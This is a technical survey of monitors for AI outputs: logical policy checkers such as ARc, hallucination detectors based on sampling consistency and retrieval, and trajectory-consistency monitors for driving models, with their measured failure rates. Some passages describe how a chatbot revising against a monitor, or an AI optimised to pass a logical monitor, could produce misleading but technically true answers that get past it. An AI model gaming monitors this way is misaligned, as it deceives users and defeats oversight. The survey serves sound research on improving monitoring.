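In ARc's strictest setting, three language models translate each answer separately, and the solver checks whether the translations imply the same claims, so formulas that look different can still agree. If they do not all agree, ARc reports an ambiguous translation. Compared with a single translation, this reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also reduced correct approvals from 317 to 169. The three translations usually take 5 to 15 seconds.

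Disagreement explains only part of the low recall. Even with one translation, ARc failed to approve 814 of the 1,131 valid answers. The policy translation is probably partly responsible, because vetting helped in the Ryanair case. After people spent several hours working on the rules, ARc approved 20 of 44 valid answers instead of 11, and none of 18 invalid ones instead of 2. Only about a third of the tests were held out from the vetting, so the rest may make the result look better than it is. Zero wrong approvals out of 18 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

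The monitor's feedback can help a chatbot improve an answer. For the park, a revised answer might say that $35.40 is not enough *unless the visitor uses credits*. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that ARc approved from 9% to 46%. Revision worked well for answers that were just missing a condition, but for only about a quarter of those with ambiguous translations. An and colleagues found that repairing the policy's variables worked better for answers with ambiguous translations.

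A chatbot that revises an answer until a monitor approves it may find wording that gets past the monitor without being right. The benchmark included 14 questions that could not be answered from the documents. After up to ten revisions, ARc had approved an answer to one of them, while three lenient judge-model methods had approved answers to all 14. ARc's strictness is an advantage here, but progress was slower than on the business policies. Its approvals on the benchmark rose from 10.5% to only 23.6%.

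### Errors in the translation

If the solver works correctly, ARc can approve a wrong answer only when the formulas misstate the policy or the answer. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) found that language models rarely introduce such misstatements deliberately when they write proofs, but they make many ordinary mistakes.

A translation error is especially bad for a monitor when it repairs a mistake in the answer, because the monitor will then approve the mistake it should have caught. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into the proof-checking language Lean. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 2% of the correct steps (18 of 1,038) but 18% of the incorrect ones (22 of 117). A common cause was that the translator silently repaired a student's small mistake, despite instructions to preserve it.

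*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* presents a monitor called NSVIF, which checks whether a piece of writing follows its instructions. It splits the instructions into separate constraints, writes a short program to check each exact constraint, such as a word count, and uses a judge model to check the others, such as whether the tone is positive. A solver then combines the results.

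NSVIF's test set had 391 texts that followed their instructions and 429 that did not. The table compares NSVIF with a plain judge model, both using GPT-4.1.

| | Wrong texts stopped | Correct texts approved |
|---|---|---|
| NSVIF | 94.6% | 95.4% |
| Judge model alone | 19.1% | 99.5% |

The judge model tended to estimate word counts instead of counting, so it approved most of the texts that broke a rule. ARc stopped 98% of the wrong outputs, slightly more than NSVIF, but approved only 15% of the correct ones. However, NSVIF's task is much easier, because the instructions are short and the text contains everything needed to check whether it follows them.

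In all 23 of NSVIF's wrong approvals, GPT-4.1 had changed the text while copying it into the checking program, and the changed version followed the instructions. Passing the original text directly to the program should prevent this. NSVIF also rejected 18 correct texts. In 12 of these, the judge model was wrong about a constraint such as tone. In another 4, GPT-4.1 could not write a working check, so NSVIF fell back on the judge. GPT-4.1 invented a constraint in one of the remaining two and miscopied the text in the other.

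Comparing several translations catches many mistakes, but not those that the translations share. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, studied formulas that are wrong but give the same solver verdict as the correct ones, such as a formula with "less than" in place of "greater than". Of 950 real translations, 260 had this problem. Agreement among five translations separated good formulas from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.863. A language model trained on examples labelled by a solver reached 0.961, but its score is still a model's estimate, without a proof to support it.

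*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks the translation of sentences into logical formulas with a program instead of a language model. The program derives the possible meanings of a sentence from a hand-written grammar of English and accepts a formula only if it is equivalent to one of them. For example, "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book. When the program had to approve the formula for every sentence of a logic puzzle before a solver could answer it, all the answers were correct. But on three collections of artificial puzzles, only 25.5% to 70.2% of the puzzles got an answer. The program also wrongly approved a few individual formulas, in some cases because they matched a reading that is grammatically possible but that nobody intends.

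### Exact facts and matters of judgement

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that helps a German expert witness write assessments of damaged medical devices. HAIMEDA compares dates, numbers and identifiers such as serial numbers exactly, after allowing for differences in format, so 2024-11-03 matches 03.11.2024. Free text, such as a description of damage, can't be compared this way, so the system calculates how similar each statement is to the source material.

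They tested the checks by inserting false information into reports and deleting true information.

| What HAIMEDA checked | Method | Fabrications caught | Omissions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required information, before writing | Logical rules | not tested | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Text patterns | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | Rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | Similarity | 72% | 65% |

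Exact comparison still missed 17% of the false dates, numbers and identifiers. The comparison itself is unambiguous, but a program first has to find these items in the text, and its patterns do not cover every way of writing them. Similarity has a deeper weakness, because a plausible false statement can be very close to a true one. "The pump failed before the fall" and "the pump failed after the fall" share nearly all their words, but an insurer may pay in only one of these cases. Sigloch and Benzmüller report no false-alarm rates, so the table does not show how much good text these checks reject while stopping bad text.

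Logic also helps more with some rules than others. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, used a language model to extract facts from a question and a solver to work out the answer. On airline baggage fees, the model GPT-OSS-120B answered 38% of questions correctly with the policy in its prompt and 100% with the solver. But on income tax, all four models they tested scored 31% with the solver, including one with only 8 billion parameters. The identical scores suggest that the main problem was the translated tax rules, which all four models shared, and not the models' reading of the questions.

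The solver made almost no difference for rules about safe behaviour at work. A model can extract a fact such as the weight of a bag, but it has to judge whether a remark is harmful. If it makes that judgement during extraction, the solver adds little. AWS likewise warns that automated reasoning needs precise rules and is unsuitable for subjective decisions.

Ordinary code may suit policies that mix both kinds of rule better than a solver does. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) breaks a policy into narrow questions for small language models and uses a program to count, compare and combine the answers. In five runs of each method on one task, two open models using these programs changed their verdict on 5–7% of the cases, compared with 26–37% for two leading reasoning models that applied the whole policy at once. The programs come with no formal guarantee, because Mazza and Levi develop them against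 the verdicts of a stronger language model, which can misread the policy.

### What follows and what people infer

Strict logic can reject answers that a lawyer would accept. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) re-examined a collection of statements about real confidentiality agreements. They changed 71 labels from "follows from the contract" to "neutral" because the inference needed an unstated assumption. For example, one contract limited the use of information to the purpose for which a party had disclosed it. It does not strictly follow that the information can be used only for purposes stated in the contract, because the contract might not state the purpose. This strictness may explain part of ARc's low recall. The problem is also hard to fix, because people disagree about which assumptions are safe, and the study's two annotators chose the same label only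 81% of the time.

A monitor that accepts whatever follows logically from verified facts can also accept statements that would mislead a reader. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that this failure is systematic. Suppose the only verified fact is that tariffs on France will rise by 10%. It follows that tariffs on France *or some other European countries* will rise by 10%, because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. But a reader will take this to mean that other countries might face higher tariffs, which the evidence does not support.

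Their other examples start from the same fact about France:

| Statement that follows | What a reader is likely to infer |
|---|---|
| If interest rates do not fall, tariffs on France will rise | If rates fall, tariffs will not rise |
| It is possible that tariffs on France will rise | They might not rise |
| Tariffs on France will rise by 10%, and tariffs on France will rise by 10% | There will be two increases |

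ARc would have the same problem. If a customer is entitled to a refund in any case, then "you will get a refund if you apply today" also follows from the policy. Adding a consistent premise never makes a valid conclusion invalid, so ARc would approve an answer that pressures the customer with a false deadline.

Chan and colleagues argue that an AI system optimised to get past a logical monitor could learn to produce misleading statements that are technically true, even if people who want to mislead usually just lie. They also doubt that showing users the logical derivation would help, because many would not read it or notice what the statement wrongly implies.

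Their proposed remedy is *claim expansion*, in which a language model lists the inferences people are likely to draw from a statement and the logical monitor checks each one against the verified facts. The statement's score is the share of inferences the monitor can confirm. The statement about France or other countries would lose points because the monitor cannot confirm that other countries might face higher tariffs.

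Chan and colleagues do not test the idea, and they recognise that the language model may invent irrelevant inferences or add social biases. They suggest discounting inferences in which the model has little confidence. A score based on the share of sound inferences can also hide a serious fault, since one seriously misleading inference among ten still leaves a score of 90%.

People also draw reasonable inferences that do not follow logically, which is a harder problem. If the verified facts include "it is possible that the Fed will raise interest rates", readers will infer that it might not raise them. Chan and colleagues use a similar example to argue against rejecting every claim that does not follow logically. The example also counts against their own remedy, under which even a word-for-word copy of the verified sentence would lose points.

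## Checks for contradiction and for factual support in generated text

A monitor can check an airline chatbot's answers about refunds against the airline's refund policy, but most questions to a language model have no such reference document. For those questions, a monitor can compare the answer with the model's other answers or search for outside evidence. Comparing answers requires no outside knowledge and works on any topic, but it finds an error only if the model's answers contradict each other.

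### Asking the same question several times

A language model picks each piece of text at random from probable options, so it can answer the same question differently. The check assumes that the answers will agree about facts the model has learned well but vary in made-up details.

Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, gives one version of the method. The model answers the question $K$ times, typically five. A language model then splits each answer into claims, which are statements short enough to be true or false on their own. For each pair of answers, the monitor divides the number of claims they share by the number that appear in either. Its alarm score is one minus the average over all pairs, where $S_j$ is the set of claims in answer $j$:

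$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{j<k} \frac{|S_j \cap S_k|}{|S_j \cup S_k|}$$

Suppose the question is who designed a certain bridge and when it opened, and the model gives these five answers:

| Answer | Designer | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brown | 1932 |
| 2 | Brown | 1932 |
| 3 | Brown | 1932 |
| 4 | Brown | 1934 |
| 5 | Clark | 1934 |

The first three answers are identical, so each of their three pairs scores 1. Answer 4 shares one claim out of three with each of the other four answers, so those four pairs score 1/3. Answer 5 shares no claims with the first three, so those three pairs score 0. The ten pairs add up to 4.33, so the average is 0.43 and the alarm score is 0.57.

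A single score does not show which claim is doubtful. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, instead compares each sentence of the answer shown to the user with the other samples. If the user sees answer 1, three of the other four samples support its claim about the designer, but only two support its claim about the year.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Samples can agree in meaning while differing in wording, and a monitor that compares words would count this as disagreement. *Semantic entropy* avoids the problem by grouping the answers first. A small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another puts two answers in the same group if each follows from the other. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is:

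$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

For example, five answers about Australia's capital might be "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney". Grouping them by exact wording gives five groups and an entropy of $\ln 5 = 1.61$, the highest possible for five answers. Grouping them by meaning puts the four Canberra answers together and Sydney in its own group, which gives an entropy of 0.50. The entropy by meaning would be zero if all five answers meant Canberra.

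Grouping can also go wrong when one answer adds detail to another. "Canberra, which has about half a million people" implies "Canberra", but not the other way round, so a test that requires each answer to imply the other would put them in different groups. This will happen more often with longer answers, which is one reason to split them into claims first.

Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known version of semantic entropy in 2024. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the method detects only some false statements, known as confabulations. These are arbitrary and change from sample to sample.

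Recent results are modest. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on answers from four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using five samples per question. On question answering, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5, and a version of SelfCheckGPT had 0.63 to 0.74. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer, had 0.67 to 0.76 and beat both methods on all four models. It needs only one answer, but it requires the model's probabilities, which outside users cannot always get.

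Repeated sampling also takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as generating a single answer, according to Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Decoding Memories*. They noticed that samples often begin with the same words, such as "The capital of Brazil is", and made sampling up to three times faster by reusing the computation for those words.

The correct answers that the monitor withholds may be a larger problem for users. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) had models decline to answer trivia questions when their sampled answers disagreed. The table gives percentages of all questions.

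| Model | Wrong answers, before → after | Correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8% → 2.1% | 79.9% → 58.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.0% → 11.3% | 77.0% → 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.5% → 1.7% | 55.5% → 14.8% |

For Llama, the check caught 86% of the wrong answers but withheld 27% of the correct ones. Because the model was usually right, only about 37% of the withheld answers were wrong. For Gemma, the check withheld few correct answers but missed half of the wrong ones.

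### Errors that never vary

A check for disagreement cannot catch a persistent error, a wrong answer that the model keeps giving. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked Llama3-8B-Instruct who was the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. The model consistently chose Rosa Parks. Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier, but Parks's story is much better known.

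If a model gives an answer with probability $p$, all $K$ samples contain it with probability $p^K$:

| Probability of the answer | In all 5 samples | In all 15 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1% | almost never |
| 0.80 | 33% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 46% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% |

A wrong answer that the model gives with probability 0.95 therefore appears in all five samples 77% of the time, and the monitor detects no disagreement. For a wrong answer with probability 0.4, this happens only 1% of the time. Taking 15 samples exposes more of the errors that the model repeats consistently, but the table applies equally to correct answers. If any disagreement raises an alarm, a correct answer with probability 0.95 triggers a false alarm 23% of the time with five samples and 54% with 15.

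Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as persistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many persistent errors, or slightly more. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to current models.

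They then tested semantic entropy on four models. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that vary but only 0.36 to 0.54 on persistent ones. It can do worse than guessing because persistent errors have almost no entropy, while some correct answers have a little and so look more suspicious. Cherif found the same reversal on four small models, which tended to agree on common misconceptions but phrased correct answers in varied ways.

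A monitor's overall AUROC therefore depends on the mix of errors. If it scores 0.90 on errors that vary and 0.45 on persistent ones, its overall AUROC is 0.81 when a fifth of the errors are persistent and 0.54 when four fifths are. The same monitor will have a lower overall AUROC on a better model that makes fewer of the varying errors.

The model's internal activity also provides some evidence of errors. Tan and colleagues trained small networks on labelled answers to recognise errors from that activity, and reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on persistent errors. A monitor can also compare the output with that of a different model, which may not share the error.

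In long answers, one invented claim can make the next look more certain. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, examined unsupported claims in long answers from four models. When one directly followed another, its semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower than the first claim's. These follow-on claims were also nearly four times as common. Chakrabarti attributes this to the model building on what it has already written. If a biography names the wrong university, for example, repeated samples may agree on a professor who taught there. A monitor should check the first doubtful claim especially carefully, because later ones may depend on it.

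### Consistency is not correctness

Rewording a question is a harder test than repeating it. Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 models on eight benchmarks by paraphrasing questions, reordering the answer options or changing the examples in the prompt. On Med-HALT, a multiple-choice medical benchmark, they put the options in 20 different orders. Llama2-13B-Chat got about 35% of the questions right whatever the order, but it changed its answer to 61% of the questions at least once. The largest model in each of five families changed at least half of its answers. Llama3-8B-Instruct was steadier, changing 31%.

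These figures count a question even if only one of the 20 orders changed the answer, so they would be lower with fewer orders. The models are also several years old. Still, the results show that a model's accuracy can stay stable while its answers change, because the questions it newly gets right under one wording offset those it newly gets wrong.

If a model gives the right answer only when the options are in a certain order, an alarm on that answer usually counts as false, even though someone who listed the options differently could have got a wrong answer. Ganesh and colleagues argue that such unstable right answers deserve as much caution as unstable wrong ones.

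They also tested whether four common detection scores track correctness or consistency. These included perplexity and the probability that the model outputs "yes" when asked whether its own answer is correct. For each of the 16 models, they compared the average scores of right and wrong answers, and then of stable and unstable answers. Four scores and three benchmarks gave 12 comparisons of each kind.

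| Benchmark | Scores that differed between right and wrong answers | Scores that differed between stable and unstable answers |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The table counts differences that were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and most of the models' errors on it were persistent, so it makes sense that the scores failed there. The researchers acknowledge that comparing averages is a crude test. A score could still separate individual answers better than the averages suggest. They also did not test semantic entropy, and Tan and colleagues' results are more direct evidence about that method.

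### Forecasts that must fit together

A monitor can also ask the model different questions whose answers constrain each other. This can expose errors even when the model repeats them every time. For example, the probabilities a model forecasts for an event and its negation must add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that the central bank will cut interest rates in March, and 0.6 that it will not. If the right probability of a cut is $p$, the forecasts are off by $|0.6 - p|$ and $|0.6 - (1-p)|$. These errors add up to at least 0.2, so at least one forecast is off by 0.1 or more. If the model gives the same two numbers in every sample, a check for disagreement between samples would find nothing wrong.

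Other constraints follow from the rules of probability:

| Forecasts | Constraint | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | They add up to 1 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| The same event by two deadlines | The later deadline is at least as probable | 0.30 by June, 0.25 by December |
| One event, and that event together with another | The combination is no more probable | 0.2 for rain, 0.3 for rain and wind |
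| Two events, both, and either | Either = first + second − both | 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 for both, 0.9 for either |

The check gives only a minimum for the error. If the right probability of a rate cut were 0.1, forecasts of 0.6 for a cut and 0.6 for no cut would be off by 0.5 and 0.3. Forecasts of 0.9 for a cut and 0.1 for no cut are coherent, so they would pass the check, but both would be off by 0.8.

Developers could make every pair of forecasts pass by rescaling them, so that 0.6 and 0.6 become 0.5 and 0.5. This removes the contradiction and the monitor's evidence that something was wrong, without adding any knowledge about the central bank.

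Extraction matters here too, because the questions must be related in exactly the way the constraint requires. For example, "the bank will raise rates" is not the negation of "the bank will cut rates". The bank may also leave rates unchanged, so forecasts of 0.3 for each would be coherent.

### Claims that a conversation has withdrawn

In a long conversation, a model may rely on a claim that the participants have since corrected. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for this problem. After each message, a language model identifies what the message does, such as reporting an observation, proposing a hypothesis or revising an earlier claim. An ordinary program then updates a map of which claims depend on which others and which still stand.

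To check a new reply, the monitor finds the reply's claim in the map and follows its links to every claim it depends on. If any of those claims no longer holds, the monitor flags the reply. In one example, a team chooses editing software partly because nobody has confirmed a need for long-running documents. When someone confirms that need, the monitor flags the choice of software but does not flag an unrelated decision about access control.

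In 64 test scenarios, the program found exactly the right set of affected conclusions every time when it followed every link, but only 13 times when it looked just one link away. The researchers supplied the correct links, so the test shows that the program works but not that a language model can build the map.

When building the map from edits to a set of logical premises, GPT-4o recorded the withdrawal of a relevant premise in 4,355 of 4,361 cases. Building it was harder for a conversation between three engineers looking for a software fault, where the best of four models interpreted only 63% of the messages exactly right. The best model got only 50% right among the messages that matter most for the monitor, which are those that changed the status of a claim or introduced a new possibility.

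He and colleagues mostly measured how much the map helps a model answer questions, and did not report how many bad replies the monitor catches or how many good ones it flags. False alarms seem likely in open conversation, because the monitor also flags any reply whose claim is not in the map, even if the claim is new and true. It also passes false claims if they rest on premises that nobody has challenged.

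### Looking for outside evidence

To catch an error that a model repeats and that nobody in the conversation has corrected, a monitor needs information from elsewhere. A retrieval-based check splits the answer into claims, searches for passages about each one, and decides whether they support it. In Cherif's version, the evidence for a claim $c$ is:

$$\text{evidence}(c) = \max_l \; P(e_l \text{ implies } c) \times \text{relevance}(e_l, c)$$

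Here $e_1, e_2, \ldots$ are the five passages that the search returns. A small model estimates the probability that each passage implies the claim, and the monitor keeps the highest probability for each claim. The alarm score is one minus the average of those highest probabilities over all the claims.

An average can hide a false claim, which is also a problem with the score that Chan and colleagues proposed. If nine claims have evidence of 0.9 and the tenth has none, the alarm score is 0.19. An answer with ten true claims and evidence of 0.8 for each scores 0.20, which is slightly worse. The formula also doesn't distinguish claims that the passages contradict from claims that they don't mention. A monitor that returned a separate verdict for each claim, including "cannot tell", would avoid both problems.

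Each step can introduce errors of its own:

| Step | What can go wrong | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | "It doubled in ten years" becomes a claim without saying what doubled | The search finds passages about something else |
| Search | The database does not contain a real paper | False alarm |
| Search | Many pages repeat the same myth | Missed error |
| Verdict | The claim reverses the order of two events in the source | Missed error if the model overlooks the difference |

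Small error rates add up over a long answer. If a monitor has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each true claim, independently of the others, it will raise at least one false alarm on 64% of answers that contain 20 true claims and no false ones.

After splitting an answer into sentences, a monitor still has to work out exactly what each one claims before it can check it. To check "crime has doubled", for example, it has to know which crimes, where, since when, and whether the figure allows for population growth. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works on fact-checking, formal methods and related standards. They found that automated systems often work out what a word like "it" refers to, but not which period, population or measure a claim is about. None of the works formally specified how to write a claim in checkable form, although professional fact-checkers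 routinely put claims in that form.

Search results also depend on wording. Ganesh and colleagues gave models passages from Wikipedia before they answered, which made more of the answers consistently right. But some persistent errors became unstable, because paraphrasing a question often led the search to different documents. A retrieval-based monitor can likewise reach different verdicts on two versions of one claim. Kekatos and colleagues note that automated fact-checkers generally don't show whether rewording a claim would have changed the verdict, or which document determined the verdict.

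Results vary widely. Cherif tested a retrieval-based check on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The check scored all the answers nearly the same and rated correct ones slightly worse than wrong ones. This is weak evidence against retrieval in general, because the models were small and each of the three benchmarks had only 50 questions. On one benchmark, 93% of the answers were wrong, which left few correct answers to compare.

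Retrieval did better in Kim and colleagues' test. When GPT-5.1 could search databases, it caught nearly all the fabricated references, but it also flagged almost half of the real ones. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) likewise conclude that retrieval deals well with factual errors but is extremely sensitive to the quality of the outside knowledge.

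### Knowledge that goes out of date

A database that was accurate when compiled becomes less reliable with time. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues point out in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (2026) that doctors revise treatment protocols and that scientific consensus shifts. A monitor that relies on an old database therefore misses errors when an outdated answer matches the database, and falsely flags correct answers that report something new.

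Two results from theoretical computer science show how serious such false alarms could be. The Exponential Time Hypothesis says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Many researchers relied on it, but in October 2026 an OpenAI system proved it false, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The second result is about matrix multiplication. The work of multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices grows as a power of $n$, and many experts expected the exponent to be 2. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI released a proof in November that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

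A monitor that stored what experts expected in 2025 would have flagged both results as errors. A monitor that stored only proved results would have done better, because the proofs known by then placed the matrix exponent between 2 and about 2.37, a range that includes 9/4, and left the Exponential Time Hypothesis open. The right verdict on both claims would have been "cannot tell", followed by a check of their proofs. To return that verdict, a monitor has to store whether each statement is a theorem, a measurement or an expectation, and as of what date.

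One outdated entry can affect others. Researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Their theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard" are still correct, but they no longer give a reason to believe the problem is hard. A database that recorded such dependencies, as He and colleagues' map does for conversations, could identify which conclusions need rechecking.

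He and colleagues also measured the effect of marking old facts as replaced. They used a benchmark made up of a long list of facts, 35% to 40% of which are replaced by later entries, and questions about the current ones. With an ordinary search, which returned old and new facts together, five models answered between 46% and 95% of the simple questions correctly. When the models received only current facts, they answered 94% to 98% correctly. On questions that required combining several facts, accuracy rose from 4–13% to 64–74%.

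In that benchmark, a later entry always replaces an earlier one, but in practice a newer source may be wrong. A monitor therefore also needs a rule for when new evidence should overturn an old verdict. Kekatos and colleagues found no work that formally specifies how to correct a published fact-check. Fact-checking organisations make these corrections by hand, dozens of times a year.

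## Checks on the planned movements of vehicles and robots

A monitor can calculate a car's stopping distance as needed, rather than rely on a database of facts that can go out of date. A driving system usually outputs its plan as a *trajectory*, a list of positions for the next few seconds, so the monitor can test the plan before the car carries it out.

### Limits that a monitor can calculate

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Its tyres can provide an acceleration of at most 8 m/s² in any direction, a reasonable figure for dry asphalt. Its shortest stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the acceleration, or 15² / (2 × 8), which is about 14 metres. The car therefore cannot follow a plan to stop within 10 metres.

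Cornering uses up grip too. On a curve with a radius of 40 metres, the sideways acceleration is 15² / 40 = 5.6 m/s², which is within the limit. Braking at 6 m/s² is also within the limit. But a plan that does both at once needs

$$\sqrt{5.6^2 + 6^2} = 8.2 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

which is more than the tyres can provide, so the monitor should raise an alarm.

These calculations are only as accurate as the estimate of grip. If a wet road reduces the limit to 5 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 22.5 metres and the car cannot take the curve at that speed. A monitor that still assumes a dry road will pass both plans.

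Extraction can also go wrong because the monitor has to calculate accelerations from positions. If the positions are 0.1 seconds apart, an error of one centimetre in one of them changes the calculated acceleration by 2 m/s². One solution is for the driving system to plan accelerations directly. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which presents a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, compares two ways of generating trajectories. 97% of trajectories stayed within a comfortable range of acceleration when the model generated accelerations and curvatures under a simple model of vehicle motion, compared with 44% when it generated the path as a few discrete codes.

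A plan can be wrong even if it respects every physical limit. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) corrupted a route planner's commands in a simulator. The faulty commands made the car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or use up the fuel it needed to finish. The researchers ran each monitor 108 times.

| What the monitor checked | Faults detected | Missions completed |
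|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 44% |
| Driving safety, looking ahead | 0% | 48% |
| Mission rules, at the present moment | 41% | 44% |
| Driving safety and mission rules, looking ahead | 59% | 73% |

The safety limits, such as the time to a collision and the distance to the road's edge, caught none of the faults because the faulty commands stayed within those limits. Checking the mission rules only at the present moment caught many faults but did not save any more missions, since it is too late to reject a command once the car has passed the checkpoint. The combined monitor did better partly because its rules matched the kinds of fault the researchers had planted.

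### Using a driving model's own words as the constraint

Someone has to write mission rules in advance, but some driving models generate a description of what they are about to do. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces both text and movements. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, for example, generates a short line of reasoning, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red", and then a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, built monitors that raise an alarm when the trajectory does not match the manoeuvre described in the text.

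They tested the monitors on DriveAlignBench, a collection of 150 pairs, each containing a piece of reasoning and a trajectory. The pairs come from Alpamayo 1.5 driving in simulated scenes that NVIDIA reconstructed from real drives.

The model's reasoning is only useful as a constraint if it is right, so the researchers first judged it without looking at the trajectory. To pass, it had to rely on things visible in the scene, propose a safe manoeuvre and give reasons that supported it. It failed in 50 of 150 cases. In 43 of those, it cited something the images did not support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" that was actually in the next lane. The reasoning was reliable in 61 of 75 cases about keeping to a lane, but in only 16 of 42 about changing lanes.

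In 26 of the 100 pairs with reliable reasoning, the trajectory was inconsistent with the text. For example, a trajectory might stay in its lane when the action described in the text was a lane change, or only slow down when it was a stop.

### Three monitors on a curved road

One of the consistent pairs shows why the comparison is difficult. The text reads "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". The road bends to the right, so the trajectory ends 6.58 metres to the right of where the car was originally pointing. But the car moves left relative to the lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

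*Label matching* translates both outputs into actions from a fixed list. It uses a dictionary of 200 phrases for the text and thresholds on speed, acceleration and curvature for the trajectory. The pair passes if every action in the text also appears in the trajectory, in the same order. On this bend, the text would give "steer left" and the path would probably give "steer right", causing a false alarm.

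*A judge with raw waypoints* handles wording that the dictionary lacks. A judge model receives the text and the car's planned position and motion at 0.8-second intervals, measured relative to the car's original heading. It scores how well they match from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. Claude Opus 5.5, used as the judge, flagged the pair because the text described a nudge to the left but the path ended far to the right.

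*A judge with lane-relative evidence* also receives the car's distance from the centre of its lane. A program takes the possible routes from a detailed map and picks the one closest to the trajectory. With the same judge, this monitor passed the pair. Because the program picks the closest route, a car that takes the wrong branch at a junction can appear perfectly centred in its lane. The judge also receives the change in heading, which may reveal the mistake.

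Yu and colleagues summarise accuracy with F1, which combines precision and catch rate into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{catch rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{catch rate}}$$

Label matching caught 9 of the 26 inconsistent pairs and raised 13 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.38. F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a monitor cannot score well by flagging everything. The table shows how lane-relative evidence changed each judge's results.

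| Judge model | Caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22 → 23 | 28 → 16 | 0.58 → 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 → 21 | 16 → 7 | 0.62 → 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 → 21 | 15 → 4 | 0.61 → 0.82 |
| Jev 1.14 | 21 → 23 | 28 → 22 | 0.56 → 0.65 |

Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Better evidence also mattered more than a stronger judge model, since the small Qwen model with lane data beat Opus without it. Some of the gain may have come from the prompt, because the researchers also adapted the instructions and examples to the new evidence.

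Some of the remaining errors are overly literal readings, as when one judge rejected a "stop" because the car was creeping forward at a few centimetres per second. Judges also made errors on "keep distance to the lead vehicle", because the evidence does not include the position of the vehicle ahead.

If only 1% of plans on ordinary roads were inconsistent, the best monitor's precision would fall from 84% to about 13%. With Qwen as the judge, requiring two alarms in a row raised precision from 58% to 88% but lowered the catch rate from 88% to 60%.

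Speed is another obstacle because the model makes ten plans a second. DeepSeek took 3.75 seconds per check, so it would miss 37 of every 38 plans. Jev, which returns a probability for each possible score instead of writing text, took about 0.1 seconds but was the least accurate judge.

### Inconsistent plans and unsafe plans

The researchers separately labelled whether each trajectory would create a hazard.

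| Trajectory | Unsafe | Safe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent with the text | 7 | 19 | 27% |
| Consistent with the text | 2 | 72 | 3% |

Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign, though the comparison rests on only nine unsafe trajectories. With lane-relative evidence, every judge flagged all seven that were inconsistent with the text. The other two did what the text described, so even a perfect consistency monitor would pass them. False alarms were common: each judge flagged between 18 and 38 of the 91 safe trajectories.

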